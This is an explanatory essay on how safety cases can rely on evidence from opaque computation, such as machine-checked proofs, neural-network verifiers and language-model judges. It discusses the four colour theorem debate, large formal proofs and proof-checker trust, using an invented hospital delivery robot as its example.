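# Standards of Evidence for Safety Cases That Rely on Opaque Computation

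## What a safety case is and where opaque computation enters it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes the case, and a regulator or other reviewer may examine it. Nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms, railways and tall residential buildings in Britain all have safety cases. Since about 2024, the developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have also adopted the method.

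The natural standard for a safety case is the human-checkable argument, which a competent person can read and verify in full without trusting a machine's output. Some of the evidence in safety cases now can't be checked this way because it comes from opaque computation, meaning computation whose result people use although nobody can follow all its steps, either because there are too many or because a machine learned them and they have no readable meaning. Examples include a proof that only software has checked and a safety score from a language model.

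### Claims, arguments and evidence

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), expects a safety case to link claims to evidence through arguments. A claim is a statement about the system that can be true or false. ONR's *Safety cases*, a June 2026 guide for inspectors, gives the example that the nuclear fuel keeps its radioactive fission products sealed in during normal operation and foreseeable faults. Evidence consists of the facts that support the claim, such as calculations, test results and operating records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a rule that bridges what we know or assume and the claim under investigation. The argument is easy to leave out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points to a template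 for frontier AI that gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, but no argument connecting the two.

*Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) gives a small example in which the top claim is that some software is correct. Test results, together with a description of how engineers chose the tests and what the tests cover, support a subclaim that the testing was adequate. Version records show that the tested software is the software in use. Without them, the rest of the evidence may concern a different program.

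That missing link is a defeater, which is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in a safety case. Rushby compares a defeater in an argument to a hazard in a system. His other example is the doubt that a theorem prover used in formal verification might be unsound, and so might accept a false statement. He wants the people who write a safety case to answer every defeater they and their reviewers can find, until nobody can think of new information that would change the verdict.

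How much a piece of evidence is worth depends on how well it separates a true claim from a false one. One measure that Rushby discusses, for evidence E and claim C, is

(P(E | C) − P(E | not C)) / (P(E | C) + P(E | not C)).

Suppose a tool passes 99% of correct systems and 1% of faulty ones. A pass then scores 0.98 on the measure. If the tool instead passes half the faulty systems, a pass scores only about 0.33, even though the tool still passes 99% of correct ones. Evidence about the tool's quality therefore matters too. In Rushby's example, the added evidence was that the specification was testable, which made the pass-or-fail verdicts more likely to be right. This evidence raised the measure from 0.49 to 0.76 but hardly changed the probability of the claim itself.

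### From Windscale to machine learning

In 1957 a reactor used to make plutonium caught fire at Windscale in north-west England. The fire led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. Safety cases followed in 1965. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes them as part of a change in the style of regulation, in which the regulator set goals and the operator, who knew the plant best, had to show how it met them.

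Other industries adopted the method after disasters of their own. The 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform led to the Cullen Report, and regulations in 1992 put some of its main recommendations into law, according to *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Railways adopted it next, and high-rise housing followed after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

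Safety cases for machine learning first covered narrow systems, such as networks that detect pedestrians, and later extended to frontier models. Google DeepMind has published one that outside reviewers have examined. Adapting safety cases from conventional engineering to machine learning is not straightforward. Unlike a reactor, which engineers design to a specification, a large model has many capabilities that its developers discover only after training it, as Lee and colleagues point out. There is also often no settled right answer to check the model's output against, and a supplier may update the model without telling the organisation that relies on it.

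The evidence for safety cases is also weaker than their wide use might suggest, even in the industries that traditionally rely on them. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that industries have adopted them because they look sensible rather than because anyone has conclusively shown that they work. The review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 found that a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. Opaque computation may fall short of the traditional standard, but the effectiveness of that standard has never been measured very well.

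### More harm, more evidence

ONR asks for evidence in proportion to the size of the risk and the complexity of the case. Civil aviation applies the same idea in DO-178C, the guidelines for aircraft software, where the number of objectives that developers must meet depends on the worst failure the software could cause. For some objectives, people other than the developers must check the work.

| Level | Worst failure | Objectives | Of these, checked independently |
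|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |

Level A has only nine more objectives than level C, but roughly four times as many that need independent checking. At the top of the scale, then, greater harm mostly calls for more independent checking of much the same evidence. In 2017, Rushby knew of no aircraft accident or serious incident that investigators had traced to a flaw in software development. He added that nobody had a good account of why the guidelines work. Without such an account, it is hard to say which objectives a new kind of evidence could safely replace.

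### Four roles for opaque computation

A computer can search for an argument, as when OpenAI's AI system found a proof that the three-dimensional incompressible Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time under a smooth external force. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) reports that OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a proof assistant in which people or machines write proofs so that a program can check every step. The truth of the result depends little on how the search went, because a bad proof should fail the check.

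Checking is a separate role, and errors in it are more dangerous. In a proof assistant, checking is done by the kernel, the small part of the software that decides whether to accept a proof. An informal argument from a language model may contain a subtle error that readers miss, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes acceptance by a small trusted kernel as a much stronger guarantee. But if the kernel is faulty, a false claim can enter the safety case as formally verified.

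Tools also play this searching role when safety cases are written, often with no kernel to check the result. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, describes a "Synthesis Assistant" that automatically assembles cases from formal theories, then adds evidence and relevant defeaters. Reviewers still have to judge whether the theories are valid and apply to the system, and whether the tools are trustworthy. Bloomfield warns that when a language model drafts the structure, the result may be plausible but wrong in ways that reviewers struggle to detect.

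Computers also measure behaviour. A learned judge is a machine-learned model, often a language model, that grades another system's behaviour. It returns a verdict, sometimes with an explanation, but nothing that a simpler program could check step by step, so confidence in its verdicts has to come from comparing a sample of them with a more reliable assessment of the same behaviour.

Finally, the opaque computation may be the system under assessment. If a trained network steers a vehicle, for example, the safety case has to establish how the network behaves without relying on an understanding of its internals. Opaque computation increasingly plays more than one of these roles in the same safety case. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) notes that AI tools may select, summarise or produce the evidence about a system that AI tools are also changing.

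ONR's new guide, a first regulatory response, calls for a safety case to disclose where and how its authors used AI, whether to draft text, compile arguments or carry out safety analysis, and for the operator to apply "appropriate oversight" to the results. The guide sets no test for how much oversight is enough when nobody can follow the computation.

### Too long to read, or nothing to read

In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their proof required a computer to check 1,834 cases, which took more than a month, and no person can go through all that work. But Duede and Davey (2024) stress in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that Appel and Haken knew exactly what the program was doing. At any moment they could in principle have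 named the case the program was checking and the rule it was applying, so the computation was opaque only because it was so long.

Duede and Davey then imagine a neural network that has learned to tell which maps can be coloured with four colours. It has never made a mistake in testing, and it approves all 1,834 cases in about a minute. Anyone can print out the network's weights, but nobody can state the rule by which it reached its answers. This opacity comes from learning, and more time spent reading the weights would not remove it. The network's good track record supports the theorem in the way that a reliable instrument supports a measurement.

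Long computations and learned ones need different remedies. If a computation is merely long, a second program with readable steps can check it. A learned computation has no such steps to check, but it can sometimes produce a proof in a formal language, which a transparent checker can then examine. Duede and Davey argue that this is enough for mathematical knowledge, even when the proof is too long for anyone to read and the model that found it is opaque. This method requires a claim that can be stated formally, and "this reply to a patient was unsafe" is not obviously such a claim.

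### Whether it is true, and whether anyone knows why

People who ask whether opaque computation is good enough for a safety case may be asking whether its result is as likely to be true as one that a person has checked, or whether anyone understands why it is true. These questions can have different answers. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) sees a real possibility that software will soon confirm a proof of an important theorem even though nobody understands the proof well enough to explain it. People have also fully understood many arguments that turned out to be wrong.

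Mathematicians lose insight when they rely on opaque computation. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) holds that formal correctness alone does not give a proof its value as a source of knowledge. Bloomfield argues that engineers need insight too, even into a brake that works, because the purpose of safety cases in the nuclear industry is to show that the people who accept a risk understand it well enough to answer for it. Insight also has a practical use, since someone has to know which assumptions no longer hold when the system or its surroundings change.

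No single person understands a whole reactor either, which complicates the demand for understanding. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) allow for this by expecting understanding to be spread across people and documents in high-stakes cases. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise the case before them. They tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. They also devised tests of these abilities, but nobody has taken the tests yet, so the demand for understanding is still supported mainly by argument.

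### A hospital delivery robot

An invented example, numbers included, will serve from here on. A robot carries medicines and linen through the corridors of a hospital, among patients, visitors and staff. Its maker wants to claim that it is acceptably safe there. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that such a claim identify the version of the system, its tasks, its operating conditions and the level of risk that counts as acceptable, so the claim covers one version of the robot, making deliveries on named floors below a set speed. The case rests on three pieces of evidence:

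- (a) a machine-checked proof that the braking logic stops the robot before contact;
- (b) a certificate that the small neural network which estimates distances tolerates sensor noise;
- (c) a log of 10,000 responses to spoken commands, which a language model has graded, in support of the claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 is unsafe.

The braking proof is opaque because of its length. Every step has a meaning, but there are too many for the maker's engineers to read, so they rely on the kernel to check them. The kernel's check is the same whether an engineer or an AI model wrote the proof. An obvious defeater is a wet floor on which the robot needs more room to stop than the proof assumes.

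With the distance network, the system under assessment is itself opaque because its rules are learned. A certificate is a record, produced with a result, that lets a separate, simpler program check the result. The network's certificate comes from a neural network verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network's outputs stay within stated limits for every input in a stated set. This certificate covers noise only up to a stated size, and a scratched sensor might produce more.

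The spoken commands are the hardest of the three because one learned system is grading another and there is no proof for a checker to verify. If unsafe responses occurred at a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, the log of 10,000 trials would contain about ten of them on average. A judge that misses a few could therefore turn a failure into a pass. This problem is separate from the limits on what 10,000 trials can show.

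The list also doesn't show that the pieces of evidence depend on one another. The braking logic acts on the network's distance estimate. If that estimate is off by more than the proof allows for, the robot can hit someone even though the proof is still valid.

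## Whether a proof too long for people to read is still a proof

The proof about the robot's braking is too long for its maker's engineers to read. Mathematicians have argued about proofs of that kind for fifty years, starting with the proof of the four colour theorem.

### How a computer came into the four colour proof

Francis Guthrie raised the four-colour question in 1852 while colouring a map of the counties of England. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879. Quanta Magazine (2023) describes it as convincing, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found a mistake in 1890.

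Kempe's plan remained usable despite the mistake. It starts with the smallest map that needs five colours, assuming such a map exists. Each region, including the area outside the map, gets a score of 6 minus the number of its neighbours. If exactly three regions meet at every corner, the scores add up to 12, so at least one region has a positive score and therefore five neighbours or fewer. Kempe tried to show that no such region can occur in this map by shrinking the map at that region, colouring the smaller map with four colours and then extending the colouring to the original, which would contradict the assumption that it needs five. This works for regions with two, three or four neighbours but fails for regions with five.

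Appel and Haken announced their proof in 1976 and published it the next year. They replaced Kempe's few cases with a long list of larger arrangements of regions, called configurations. They had to show that the list is unavoidable, meaning that any smallest five-colour map would contain at least one configuration from it, and that each configuration is reducible, meaning that it cannot occur in such a map. To prove the list unavoidable, they moved the scores between regions according to fixed rules. This leaves the total at 12, so some region must end up with a positive score, and they checked by hand that a listed configuration appears wherever this happens.

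The computer tested each configuration for reducibility by working through the possible colourings of the ring of regions around it. Womack (1993), in *The Crucial Role of Proof*, reports that one ring of 13 regions had 66,430 colourings, while a ring of 14 had 199,291 and took about ten minutes to test. The whole list, which Appel and Haken cut from 1,834 configurations to fewer than 1,500, took more than 1,200 hours on an IBM mainframe. The referees checked the hand-made part from Appel and Haken's notes, but used a separate computer program to check reducibility.

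The error that later caused the most concern in Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem was in the part that people could read. Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, worked through about 40% of that part for a master's thesis in 1981 and found a significant mistake, which Appel and Haken corrected. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) repeats Appel's description of an early audience at Berkeley, where people over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, and people under forty could not believe that 700 pages of hand calculation were. In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner completed a version in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, which removed the need to trust the special-purpose programs.

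### Tymoczko's argument

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko accepted the four-color theorem, but argued in 1979 that accepting it meant changing the idea of a proof. His argument depended on whether a proof is "surveyable", meaning that people can check it and comprehend it in its entirety.

1. Proofs are convincing, surveyable and formalizable (a formal system can express them).
2. The proof of the four colour theorem is convincing and formalizable, but it is not surveyable, because nobody could check the computer's part in a lifetime.
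3. People have to rely on the computer for that part, and their confidence in computers rests on empirical facts about the machines.
4. The proof therefore contains something like an experiment, and people know the theorem a posteriori, which means from experience rather than by reasoning alone.

Tymoczko concluded that several common beliefs about mathematics were wrong: that people know all its theorems a priori (by reasoning alone), that it has no empirical content, that it never uses experiments, and that its theorems are more certain than anything in natural science. For a safety case, only the loss of certainty matters much. Safety cases already rely on empirical evidence such as brake tests and operating records, so a partly empirical proof does no harm. But if a machine-checked proof is less certain than one on paper, it gives weaker support to the safety claim.

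The premise that nobody can survey the proof depends on what "survey" means. Secco and Pereira point out that Tymoczko sometimes uses the word for taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes for checking every step. They adopt the philosopher Bassler's distinction, in which a proof is locally surveyable if people can check each step, and globally surveyable if they can understand why steps of that kind are enough to prove the theorem. The four colour proof fails only the local test. A reader who has followed the plan above knows why the theorem must be true if every configuration on the list is reducible, and roughly what the program did to test each one.

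### Whether running a program is an experiment

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. When a good mathematician writes a correct argument that Teller cannot follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and he saw no reason to treat a computer's argument differently. Womack also holds that whether something is a proof is separate from whether people can recognise it as one. This is a good answer to the claim that the concept of proof has changed, but it is less helpful to an engineer who has to decide whether to rely on a result, because she still doesn't know whether the argument is correct.

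Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed with Tymoczko that computation has an empirical side, but they denied that computers had introduced it. Someone who adds up a long column of figures by hand believes the total only if she also believes, from experience, that she made no slips and read the answer correctly. If relying on such beliefs turns a proof into an experiment, mathematicians were doing experiments long before 1976. That leaves the error rates of people and machines to compare. The logician Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know a theorem proved by computer only a posteriori, but held that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's.

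Tymoczko's argument also leaves out a difference between calculations and experiments. Two careful runs of an experiment may give different results without either being wrong, but if two runs of the same calculation disagree, at least one contains a mistake. In a 1984 passage that Secco and Pereira quote, Appel drew the practical consequence that a reader with doubts could write her own program, type in the same data and compare the results.

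In a 1998 reply, Tyler Burge challenged the premise that people must first establish that the computer is reliable. A mathematician working through a long proof relies on her memory of having proved earlier steps without first testing that memory, and this doesn't turn those steps into empirical claims. Burge thought that people may accept what they remember, or what others tell them, unless they have a reason for doubt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* notes that he extended this account of testimony to computer-aided proof. On his view, Appel and Haken inferred the theorem from the reasoning that the computer carried out, and the machine's track record was not one of their premises. Duede and Davey agree, as long as the program automates reasoning that people could do themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* disagrees,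 excluding both memory and testimony as bases of a priori knowledge.

Even if Burge is right, his argument does not help a safety case much. The entitlement lasts only as long as nobody has a reason for doubt, and people preparing a safety case are supposed to look for such reasons. A known bug in the checking program would remove the entitlement until someone showed that the bug did not affect the proof. A regulator will in any case want positive evidence that the program works, which is the empirical evidence that Tymoczko said everyone was relying on.

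### How well people check proofs

Tymoczko's comparison also assumes that proofs on paper are highly reliable. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis described them less favorably in 1979, arguing that mathematicians usually come to believe a theorem through a social process rather than because someone has derived it step by step from axioms. In their account, colleagues read the proof, lecture on it, simplify it and use the theorem in further work, where a mistake would probably cause trouble. De Millo and his co-authors expected that formal proofs about software would not go through this process, because such proofs are long and dull and nobody would want to read them.

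Lipton's *the four color theorem* (2009) describes part of this process. The Yale mathematics department quickly invited Haken to speak, and he explained the history of the problem, earlier approaches and the new proof to a full room. The process depends on attention, so it works best for results that many people care about. The braking proof for one hospital robot is likely to get little attention outside the company.

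Reviewers' attention can also run out before they finish checking a proof. The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied heavily on computer calculation. After about four years of work, a panel of twelve referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all of it. The journal's editor decided to publish it with a disclaimer. Hales then led a project to rewrite the whole proof for proof assistants, which the team finished in 2014. Hales (2026) says in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the project took about 20 work-years and that the rewritten proof is about 500,000 lines long.

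A doubt of 1% is small for a theorem and large for a safety claim. Since a sound proof guarantees its conclusion,

P(claim false) = P(proof flawed) × P(claim false | proof flawed).

Suppose that a proof has a 1% chance of containing a flaw, and that nine out of ten flawed proofs still have a true conclusion. The chance that its conclusion is false is then 1 in 1,000. A maker could not use that proof alone to claim that the chance of a fault in the braking logic is one in a million.

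In October 2026 a much larger body of refereed work went through a machine check: the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. They announced around 1980 that it was complete, but a substantial gap remained until 2004. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in Lean in 24 days. The work exposed many errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses, but the team also had to resolve 34 more noteworthy departures from the published record, about one for every 440 pages.

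The most serious problem was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which helps to show that the list of finite simple groups is complete. Mathematicians had relied on the 1986 proof for 40 years, but it depends on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. The theorem is still true, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues prove it another way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

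The four colour theorem also turned out to be true despite the mistake in Kempe's proof. Mathematicians usually try to prove statements that they already have good reason to believe, so a statement with a flawed proof is often still true. The maker of a new robot has no comparable reason to assume that its braking logic is right, and should expect a smaller share of flawed proofs to have true conclusions. Axiom's list of errors shows that careful refereeing by experts is less reliable than people tend to assume when they ask whether a computer can match it. The list does not show how often machine checking itself goes wrong, which depends on the kernel and everything around it.

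### The dispute of 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis is a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) gives the proof's length as 17 million lines of Lean, which no person has read through. At ten seconds a line, one reader would need about 24 working years, and a single line of Lean can stand for many logical steps.

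Alpöge did not publish a readable version. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he first described the written draft as more than 250,000 pages of "slop", then later admitted that the figure was a joke and the draft was 60,000 pages long. A day after the release, the organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in the proof.

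People could follow the plan of the four colour proof, but nobody can yet explain the plan of this one, so for now it fails the global test of surveyability as well as the local one. In *AI is turning math into a science*, Cutts (2026) makes a comparison like Tymoczko's, saying that mathematicians used to be both the telescope and the astronomer, and that AI is changing that.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible so that mathematicians can share it and learn from it. An intelligible proof also lets people believe a result without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle they can check the proof themselves. De Toffoli and Duede concede that ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians often have to trust one another outside their own fields.

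The problem is the phrase "in principle". Womack had already noted that Tymoczko must have meant surveyable in practice, since a person who lived long enough could carry out every step of the four colour calculation. Such a person could also check 17 million lines of Lean, so the Riemann proof qualifies if a proof only has to be checkable in principle. If one person must be able to check it in practice, then the 15,000 pages on finite simple groups probably don't qualify either, though mathematicians have counted them as a proof for decades. De Toffoli and Duede have a stronger argument about insight, because each article in the classification contains ideas that somebody understood and could teach to others.

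Duede and Davey held that a transparent checker is enough for knowledge of a theorem. This is compatible with Duede's later position if mathematicians want more from a proof than to know that the theorem is true.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, wrote *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) in response to the 722 articles of new mathematics that OpenAI released on one day in October, many of them with Lean files. He sees a proof as a dialogue between someone who makes a claim and a sceptic who refuses to believe it until the argument leaves no choice. Lean automates the sceptic's role. Friedman believes results that Lean has checked, but he considers this "basically an appeal to authority" and says he does not know the results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

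An appeal to authority can still be a good reason, depending on the authority. This one is unusually open to challenge because anyone with a suitable computer can repeat the check, while a reader who doubts a referee's report can't simply rerun it. McBurnett downloaded all the Lean proofs in OpenAI's release and ran checks on them without understanding any of them.

Hales gives the clearest statement of the opposite view. He cares about the "unparalleled reliability" of mathematics "in support of science and civilization". He does not dismiss understanding, but by this standard a proof that software has checked down to the rules of logic is better than a readable one that referees could not finish checking. Hales has had both kinds of proof for the same theorem. The formal definition of proof also supports his view. Nesterov (2026) recalls in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that David Hilbert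 defined a proof as a sequence of statements in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. This definition sets no requirements for length or readability. Nesterov adds that hardly anyone works this way, and knows of no mathematician who has ever submitted an article with proofs in strict Hilbert form.

Filippo Nuccio, a maintainer of Mathlib, argues in *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026) that we need not choose between checking mathematics and understanding it, because people understand it better by formalising it. This is easy to believe of the Kepler project, on which people spent 20 work-years, but harder to believe of 43 million lines that AI agents wrote in 24 days. Axiom's staff did, however, get a new result in group theory from that work.

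### Warrant and understanding

Much of this disagreement is about whether people want good reason to believe a result (warrant) or an understanding of why it is true. *¿Una prueba matemática que sólo una máquina entiende es una prueba?* (Wicho, 2026) reproduces in Spanish a remark by the astrophysicist Katie Mack that illustrates the difference. She said that before the AI proof, people were reasonably sure of the Riemann hypothesis but did not know why it was true, and that now they are sure but still do not know why.

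Tymoczko, Detlefsen and Luker, and Burge all argued about warrant, mostly about whether it is empirical rather than how strong it is. Teller was concerned with what the word "proof" means. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described how people produce warrant and understanding together by reading and reusing one another's work. If a reliable program does the checking, their objection to unread proofs is much weaker as regards warrant but just as strong as regards understanding. De Toffoli and Duede appeal to both, and their case is better on understanding. Friedman asks for a warrant so personal that he can get it only by understanding the proof himself. Hales is concerned with warrant.

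None of these arguments shows that a proof provides less justification for the claim that the robot stops before contact merely because the proof is long. A long proof checked by a reliable program can deserve more confidence than a shorter one read by tired referees. Understanding the proof helps if the maker later fits a heavier battery, because engineers can work out how much of the safety margin the extra weight uses up. Without that understanding, they can only rerun the check with the new weight, and if it fails they may have little idea what to fix.

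## What has to be trusted when a machine checks a proof

Engineers who can't read the proof about the robot's braking can still find out what the proof checker does, how much of it must be correct for its result to be right, and what else that result depends on.

### Finding a proof and checking one

Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some trial and error. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication, and the check is the same whether the numbers came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or a neural network. Similarly, finding a formal proof may take insight or enormous computing power, but each step of the finished proof has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a simple program can confirm that it does.

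The kernel of a proof assistant is a checker of this kind. Suppose that the robot's maker has already established two facts, which it labels h1 and h2:

- h1: if there is an obstacle, the brake signal is on;
- h2: if the brake signal is on, the motor is off.

The maker wants to prove that if there is an obstacle, the motor is off. In Lean a proof is an expression, and here it could be `fun o => h2 (h1 o)`. This is a function that turns any proof `o` that there is an obstacle into a proof that the motor is off. The kernel checks it in four steps.

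1. It records o as a proof of "there is an obstacle", because the expression starts with that assumption.
2. It checks that h1 can be applied to o. Since h1 needs a proof of an obstacle, and o is one, the result is a proof of "the brake signal is on".
3. It checks that h2 can be applied to that result. It can, and this gives a proof of "the motor is off".
4. It compares what the whole expression proves with the statement that the maker wanted to prove. They match, so it accepts the proof.

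If a language model had proposed `h1 (h2 o)` instead, the kernel would have rejected it, because h2 takes a proof about the brake signal and o is about an obstacle. A proof of 17 million lines goes through the same kind of check, with more rules and far more steps.

### A certificate that a formula has no solution

A SAT solver is a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. When it finds some, anyone can put them into the formula and see that they work. When it reports that there are none, the cause might be a bug, since solvers are usually complicated and tuned for speed. Solvers therefore also write a certificate for this result, often in the DRAT format or the more detailed LRAT format.

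Take a formula with two variables, a and b, and four clauses that must all be true:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

An LRAT certificate that this formula has no solution needs only two lines:

```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line adds clause 5, which contains only variable 1, a. The numbers after the zero identify the clauses that justify it, 1 and 2. The checker sets a to false. Clause 1 then requires b to be true and clause 2 requires it to be false, so a must be true. The second line adds clause 6, which is empty and so can never be true, and lists clauses 5, 3 and 4 as its justification. Clause 5 requires a to be true and clause 3 then requires b to be true, but this makes clause 4 false, so the formula has no solution.

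A DRAT certificate leaves out the pointers, so the checker has to find the relevant clauses itself. This makes the file smaller but the checker slower and more complicated. Both formats also allow steps that add a clause that doesn't follow from the earlier ones, as long as a simple test shows that it can't make a solvable formula unsolvable.

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used this method on a problem about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 for which a² + b² = c². They wanted to know whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple has just one colour. Each triple gives two clauses, one to rule out all red and one to rule out all blue. The solver found such a colouring for the numbers up to 7,824, but none exists for the numbers up to 7,825. There are about 10^2355 ways to colour those numbers, far too many for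 any computer to try one by one.

The DRAT proof that none of them works takes up almost 200 terabytes. That is about 3,000 times as large as the fully written-out Riemann proof published with *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), which takes up 62 gigabytes. The extra length doesn't change the kind of trust the proof about triples needs. A sceptic has to trust the translation of the problem into clauses and the program that checks the certificate, but not the solver.

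### Reading the checker instead of the proof

*How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack 1997) gives the classic argument for trusting a proof because a simple program has checked it. Pollack separates the question of whether a file contains a derivation in a given logic from the question of whether the statement it proves means what people say it means. A machine can check the derivation, but only a person can judge the meaning. He proposes a checker that does no searching and only confirms that each step follows by a rule. Such a program can be short enough to read, so a person can believe the result by understanding the checker instead of the proof.

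Checking proofs by machine only helps if the checker is shorter than the proofs. J Moore, one of the developers of the theorem prover NQTHM, once commented that for years the program was longer than all the proofs it had checked, so anyone who wanted to believe them would have done better to read the proofs.

The argument also partly answers the objection from De Millo, Lipton and Perlis that formal proofs would lack the social process of mathematics. Pollack agrees that this process matters, but thinks formal proofs can have one too if many people check them with programs they have examined themselves. For the same reason, he rejects using a cryptographic stamp to certify that some tool has accepted a theorem. A regulator needs the braking proof itself to repeat the check, because a signed statement that the proof passed only reports the maker's claim.

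### Two designs for a proof assistant

Lean stores each proof as an expression like the one about the motor, and can export it to a file for other programs to check. Logicians call this property the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who started the Automath project in the 1960s. Rocq also stores proofs as expressions.

The other main design comes from LCF, a proof assistant that Robin Milner and his colleagues developed in the 1970s. An LCF kernel is a small set of functions that each carry out one rule of logic, rather than a program that examines a finished proof. A theorem is a kind of data that only these functions can create. To prove the claim about the motor, a program would call one function to assume that there is an obstacle, another to apply h1 and then h2, and a third to turn the assumption into the "if" part of the conclusion. Even if the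 program contains mistakes, the programming language prevents it from creating a theorem in any other way. The finished theorem carries no record of its proof. HOL Light and Isabelle follow this design.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, defends the LCF design, which he used when he created Isabelle. He compares storing proof objects to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown, and says he knows of no case of an independent checker detecting an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, reported several mistakes in Lean's kernel that nanoda, an independent checker, did catch. These come close to the kind of case Paulson said he did not know of, although a researcher at OpenAI found them with a security-focused AI system, not by noticing that the two checkers disagreed.

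Checking the Riemann proof with Lean's own comparison tool takes about 100 gigabytes of memory, and some mathematicians are proposing libraries of over a billion lines. De Moura (2026) concedes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the current way of using external checkers won't work for libraries that large.

Paulson's better argument is about how much the kernel has to do. In Lean and Rocq, the kernel contains rules for inductive types, the standard way to define things like lists and trees. In the systems Paulson prefers, people derive such definitions from a few axioms. This is tedious, but a mistake in the derivation can't produce a contradiction. HOL Light's kernel has fewer than 500 lines, according to Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof*, so a person can check it by hand. Paulson recommends HOL Light or the related HOL4 to anyone whose main concern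 is soundness, and admits that Isabelle has had more bugs than either.

A small kernel and a stored proof are separate advantages, and a system can have both. Pollack suggested writing the independent checker in the LCF style, so that very few of its lines are critical. A stored proof matters more for a safety case than for a mathematician working alone, because a regulator can check the proof with a program it chooses, without running any of the maker's code.

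### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a checked result to be true. For a proof in Lean, it consists of:

- the axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof;
- the kernel;
- the compiler, which turns the kernel's source code into machine instructions;
- the runtime, which manages memory and does arithmetic with large numbers while the kernel runs;
- the operating system and the hardware;
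- the software that reads the proof file and displays the statement and its axioms;
- the definitions in the statement, which can be wrong even if everything else works.

The axioms are the easiest part to inspect. Sutherland used a Lean command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and found only Lean's three standard ones for the Riemann hypothesis and the four related theorems in the release. These axioms state that two statements which imply each other are equal, that an element can be chosen from any non-empty type, and that equivalent objects become equal when grouped into classes. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found the same three in a separate check.

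Lean's logic as a whole is consistent if and only if ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, remains consistent when one adds infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sets so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. This equivalence doesn't guarantee that Lean and the stronger set theory prove the same theorems, but *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that they do prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

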